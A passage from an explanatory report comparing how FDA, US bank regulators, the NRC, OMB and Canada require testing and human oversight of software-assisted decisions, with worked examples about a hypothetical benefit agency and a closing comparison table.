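In the 2016 edition, FDA recommended at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Nurses and patients who use the same device would count as two groups, so the test would need 30 people. FDA based the figure partly on a 2003 study by Faulkner, who watched 60 people use a program and drew smaller samples from the results. Samples of 15 found 97 per cent of the known problems on average, and never less than 90 per cent. Doubling the sample to 30 raised the average only to 99 per cent.

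Those are percentages of the problems that turned up in one piece of software. They do not mean that 15 people will find 97 per cent of the problems in any design. FDA acknowledges that the chance of meeting a problem varies with the user, the task and the setting. The rarer a mistake, the more likely a small test is to miss it:

| Share of users who would make the mistake | Chance that at least one of 15 makes it |
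|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

If none of the 15 participants makes a particular mistake, the true rate could be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, a manufacturer would need 299 independent participants with no failures. FDA describes the test as mainly qualitative, with the aim of finding which part of the design causes a mistake and why, and does not set a numerical pass mark.

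The method is well suited to finding badly designed screens. Suppose 30 per cent of reviewers would approve a wrong flag because a red banner misled them. In a test with 15 reviewers, each seeing one such flag, at least one would almost certainly make this mistake, and an interview might reveal that the banner caused it. But the estimated error rate would be uncertain by about 23 percentage points either way. The hypothetical agency would still need the larger test with seeded errors to check its own pass mark.

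### When a clinician's review takes software outside the device rules

US law does not count decision-support software as a medical device if it meets four criteria, which FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a diagnosis or a clinical guideline. It must support a health professional's decision instead of directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently and not rely mainly on the software.

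Mammography software like that in the MASAI trial fails the first criterion, because it analyses images. Software that matches a patient's record to treatment guidelines and lists the options can meet all four. FDA says it will not enforce the device requirements for such software when it offers only one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions.

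FDA also takes the urgency of a decision into account, because it considers that a professional who must act quickly is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack from ordinary records can therefore fall under FDA's lenient policy, while software that predicts one in the next 24 hours remains a device on which FDA focuses its oversight. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and left unclear when a decision becomes time-critical. An alert that gives a few hours' warning of sepsis would seem to count as a device.

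FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, describing the data and validation results in plain language, and telling the user when an input is missing or unexpected. Flagging missing inputs would expose assumptions like the one Dutta and colleagues described, in which software treated a blank oxygen entry as normal breathing. FDA also warns against overloading users with information.

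Under this approach, software can avoid device review based on a human check that nobody has measured. The legal question is whether the developer intends a professional to be able to check the recommendation, and FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their design allows it. Yet in the trials by Qazi and colleagues, trained doctors with time to think scored lower when the advice they received contained planted errors. A hospital that buys such software should run the usability test itself.

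### Planning changes to a model in advance

US law also lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that the plan describe each intended modification, the method for developing and validating it, and its likely benefits and risks. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes by the agreed method without a new submission, though changes outside the plan may need one.

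The hypothetical agency could adopt the idea without a regulator. Its board might approve in advance any flagging threshold between 0.55 and 0.65, as long as a replay and a silent trial showed no more than 600 flags a month and at least 40 per cent of them correct. A new screen would fall outside that plan and need a new test. Under FDA's human factors guidance, that test can concentrate on the tasks that the change affects, so the agency would not have to repeat everything.

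Such a plan works best for changes whose effects the developer can measure without users. For a new threshold, the agency should add its reviewers' detection rate to the conditions.

### Banking: strong on outcomes, weak on reviewers

On 17 April 2026, three US banking regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) replaced their guidance on model risk with the same new text. The Federal Reserve's version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is letter SR 26-2 and supersedes SR 11-7 from 2011.

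SR 26-2 describes validation as checking whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are. This normally happens before first use. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Validation includes checking the conceptual soundness of the model's design and assumptions, and **outcomes analysis**, which compares predictions with actual results. Monitoring continues after approval because customers, products and markets change.

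Suppose a bank's model predicts that 4 per cent of 1,000 borrowers will default. The bank expects 40 defaults, give or take about 12, but 58 people default. Under SR 26-2, the bank, rather than the regulators, sets the limits for such a deviation, and exceeding them may warrant adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

Benefit agencies could usefully copy outcomes analysis from banks, though it is easier for banks because missed payments appear in their own records. SR 26-2 contains no guidance on how banks should handle the missing outcomes of applicants they reject.

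The new guidance is looser than the old in several ways:

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A quantitative method that turns data into estimates | A "complex" quantitative method, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
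| Review | At least once a year for each model | As often as the model's risk and use warrant |
| Independence | Validators generally separate from developers and users | Quality of the review matters more than organisational structure, though challengers still need enough independence |
| Overrides | Track them, examine the reasons and measure how they perform | No mention |

The last change is a loss for human oversight. Under SR 11-7, frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, were signs that the model might need revision. Suppose the hypothetical bank's staff accept 100 applicants whom the model would have rejected. The model predicted that 12 per cent of them would default, but only three do. The staff may be using information that the model lacks. Their overrides also give the bank outcome data on people it would otherwise have turned away, although staff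 will have picked the most promising ones. Banks can still do this analysis under SR 26-2, but it is no longer part of the guidance.

SR 26-2 also does not recommend testing the people who use a model. It encourages user feedback and calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts with the knowledge, independence and standing to get a model changed. Both help with systemic oversight, but neither shows whether a loan officer notices a wrong score late in the working day.

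Both letters are guidance. SR 26-2 states that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, though supervisors can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that stem from poor model risk management. The regulators expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Binding laws still apply, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give rejected applicants reasons.

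### The gap for generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", but it covers other AI models. A bank's general risk management practices should determine the controls for excluded tools. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

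The exclusion can easily split one decision between two regimes. Suppose a lender uses a language model to read payslips and a statistical model to turn the figures into a credit score. SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the language model. If the language model misreads a monthly salary as a fortnightly one, the score may be wrong even though the scoring model works as designed. Outcomes analysis might reveal extra defaults, but only after the lender had made the loans.

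A sensible lender would validate the whole process, from payslip to decision, even if the guidance doesn't cover all of it. SR 26-2 partly supports this by recommending that banks assess data quality and the combined risk of models that depend on each other. But it leaves out newer tools, so until regulators offer something better, banks have less specific guidance on the systems that are hardest to test. The omission is arguably reasonable, because methods for validating a fixed scoring formula may not suit an agent that chooses its own steps.

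SR 26-2 also excludes fixed rules, so Robodebt's averaging would probably not count as a model. A bank that used such a rule would have to catch the error through its other controls.

### Nuclear control rooms: validating the crew and the design together

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews human factors before it licenses a plant. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711; O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out how its staff review applications for new plants, standard designs and changes to existing licences. It is guidance for the reviewers, so an applicant may propose another approach. However, NRC regulations require control rooms to reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles, and no plant can operate without a licence.

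The programme starts long before any test. Designers study operating experience at similar plants, divide functions between people and machines, analyse the tasks, and work out staffing, displays, procedures and training. Once the plant is running, its operator monitors human performance to check that later changes have not undone the results.

Near the end of the design comes **integrated system validation**, in which working crews run the simulated plant. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997), in *Integrated System Validation*, developed a method and review criteria for it. The main steps are:

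1. **Choose the conditions.** The test team samples normal operation, equipment failures and accidents, including failures of the displays themselves. It includes the human actions that matter most to safety, and difficulties such as a high workload.
2. **Prepare the simulator.** The screens, controls, alarms and procedures should match the final design, and the simulated plant should respond as the real one would and at the same speed.
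3. **Select the crews.** Participants should resemble the operators who will run the plant. The designers stay out, as do people who took part in earlier evaluations.
4. **Set the measures.** The team decides which results count as a pass. It also measures workload and whether the crew understands the state of the plant, which helps to explain a failure.
5. **Rehearse the test.** A crew that will not take part in the main test tries out the scenarios, so the team can correct faults in the method.
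6. **Run the scenarios.** Crews work through them in different orders, so that practice does not favour one scenario. The observers don't prompt them.
7. **Resolve the problems.** The team traces each failure to its cause, the designers correct it, and the crews test the correction where necessary.

Suppose a scenario combines a cooling-water leak with a faulty sensor that still shows a normal level. The crew has 20 minutes to notice the conflict and start backup cooling. Three crews take 12, 17 and 22 minutes, so the third fails. The team finds that the reading that would have exposed the faulty sensor was on a different screen. The designers put the two readings side by side and repeat the scenario with a crew that has not seen it.

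In this test the fault produces its own alarms and misleading readings. Boeing left these out of its simulator tests of MCAS. The test also covers the crew's teamwork, because four operators who each understand their own display can still fail if nobody combines what they know.

The method has limits, even in a very good simulator. Few crews can take part, because each has several qualified people and the sessions take days. If 10 per cent of all crews would fail a scenario, there is still a 59 per cent chance that five crews would all pass it. Adding scenarios tests more kinds of failure but does not add crews. A session of a few hours also cannot reproduce months in which nothing goes wrong. A pass is therefore good evidence that qualified crews can handle the chosen conditions, but weak evidence of how often they would fail.

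### US federal agencies: minimum practices for high-impact AI

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, which binds most federal agencies but not state or local ones. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, such as one about a person's rights, safety or access to government services. A system that meets this definition is high-impact even if a person is involved in the decision. If the hypothetical agency were federal, its model would very probably be high-impact.

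For high-impact AI, the agency must follow these minimum practices:

- test the system before use in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and plan how to reduce the risks;
- complete an impact assessment, covering the purpose, the data, the likely effects and an independent review;
- monitor performance and harmful effects after release;
- train and assess the people who operate the system;
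- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm;
- offer people affected by a decision a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal;
- seek feedback from users and the public.

M-25-21 comes close to a closed loop. Its requirement to assess operators is especially useful, and an agency could meet it by testing whether they catch seeded errors. But a quiz after an online course might also count, because the memo does not set a detection rate or require a simulation with realistic work.

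Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to implement and document the practices. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system, but its chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. Limited pilots can also be exempt. The main checks come from inside the government, because the agency's own officer grants the waivers and OMB receives reports of them.

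The fact that the deadline has passed is not evidence that an agency has complied, and neither is an entry in the inventory of AI uses that it must publish. An entry can record that staff were trained without showing whether they reject wrong outputs. Someone judging a system should ask for the test report, the impact assessment, the results of the operators' assessment and any waiver. The hypothetical agency could produce all four documents even though its reviewers confirm 30 per cent of wrong flags.

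### Canada: human involvement by level of impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. It covers systems based on fixed rules, so it would apply to a scheme like Robodebt, which the EU AI Act might not cover.

A department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publishes the result. The score places the system at one of four levels, and the requirements increase with the level.

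| Level | Likely effects | Who may make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High; lasting and difficult to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high; irreversible | A person |

Other duties include testing data for unintended bias before launch, monitoring outcomes, explaining decisions and telling people how to challenge them. Systems at Level II and above need peer review. Level III systems also need approval from the department's most senior official, and Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issues the directive.

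Matching human involvement to potential harm is a reasonable way to use limited staff, but much depends on how the harm is scored. A hypothetical department might argue that a wrong debt of $400 is reversible because it can refund the money, but a refund does not reverse the harm to a claimant who has lost a home in the meantime. If the department assigned the system Level II, software could issue every notice without human involvement.

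A higher level does not guarantee a better decision either. At Level III a person must decide, but the directive does not require the department to measure how often that person catches an error. Green found this weakness in many human oversight policies, although the directive's peer review, monitoring and approval rules give a department other chances to find the problem.

### What can move from one sector to another

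The practices that transfer best to other sectors are cheap and do not depend on the technology. Any organisation can interview people after a mistake and retest each remedy. The FDA's refusal to accept a promise of more training would be particularly valuable in public administration, where training is often the quickest answer. Agencies can also compare predictions with outcomes, as banks do, if they pay for the random audits needed to find the missing outcomes.

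The main cost of integrated system validation in a nuclear plant is a simulator that reproduces the physics of the reactor. An office can copy its case software for far less, but its staff may be less prepared than a nuclear crew. Nuclear operators hold licences, practise regularly in simulators and have written procedures for many emergencies. A benefit reviewer may have had two days' training and may leave within a year, so an office would have to repeat its test more often.

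Knowing how equipment can fail is another advantage that does not always transfer to other sectors. Engineers can list many of the ways a pump or valve may fail and build scenarios around them. A model trained on past claims can go wrong because of a combination of circumstances that nobody thought to list, so scenario tests of such a model need silent trials, audits and appeals to back them up.

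The hypothetical agency could use the medical method to find confusing screens, the nuclear method to test reviewers under a realistic workload, and outcomes analysis to check the results after release. Canada's levels could help it decide where to put the most effort. None of the four sectors specifies an acceptable rate of wrong debts, so the agency would still have to set one and defend it.

| Document | Legal force and who checks | Feedback | Operating conditions | Testing before release | Testing with real users |
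|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO 14971** | Voluntary; FDA recognises it | Information from use leads back to the risk analysis | Intended use and foreseeable misuse | Checks that controls work | Through IEC 62366-1 |
| **IEC 62366-1** | Voluntary; FDA recognises it | Through ISO 14971 | Users, tasks and setting | Evaluation of the final design | Yes, for selected situations that could cause harm |
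| **FDA, human factors** | Guidance; FDA reviews submissions | Known problems with earlier or similar devices | Users, uses and setting | Validation of the final design | Yes, usually at least 15 people per group |
| **FDA, decision support** | Guidance on a binding law; FDA enforces the law | Not a main subject | Users, patients, inputs and urgency | Description of validation results | In some cases |
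| **SR 26-2** | Guidance that supervisors do not enforce | Outcomes analysis, monitoring and user feedback | Purpose and limits of the model | Validation, with room for urgent use | Not requested |
| **NUREG-0711** | Guidance for reviews under binding licensing rules; NRC staff check | Operating experience and monitoring of human performance | Plant conditions, tasks and staffing | Integrated system validation | Yes, with qualified crews in a simulator |
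| **M-25-21** | Binding on most US federal agencies; their AI officers and OMB check | Monitoring, appeals and public feedback | Purpose, data and likely effects | Required, subject to waivers and pilots | Assessment of operators, without a set method |
| **Canada's Directive** | Binding on federal departments; senior officials and the Treasury Board check | Outcome monitoring and ways to challenge decisions | Impact assessment | Bias tests, and peer review from Level II | Not express |
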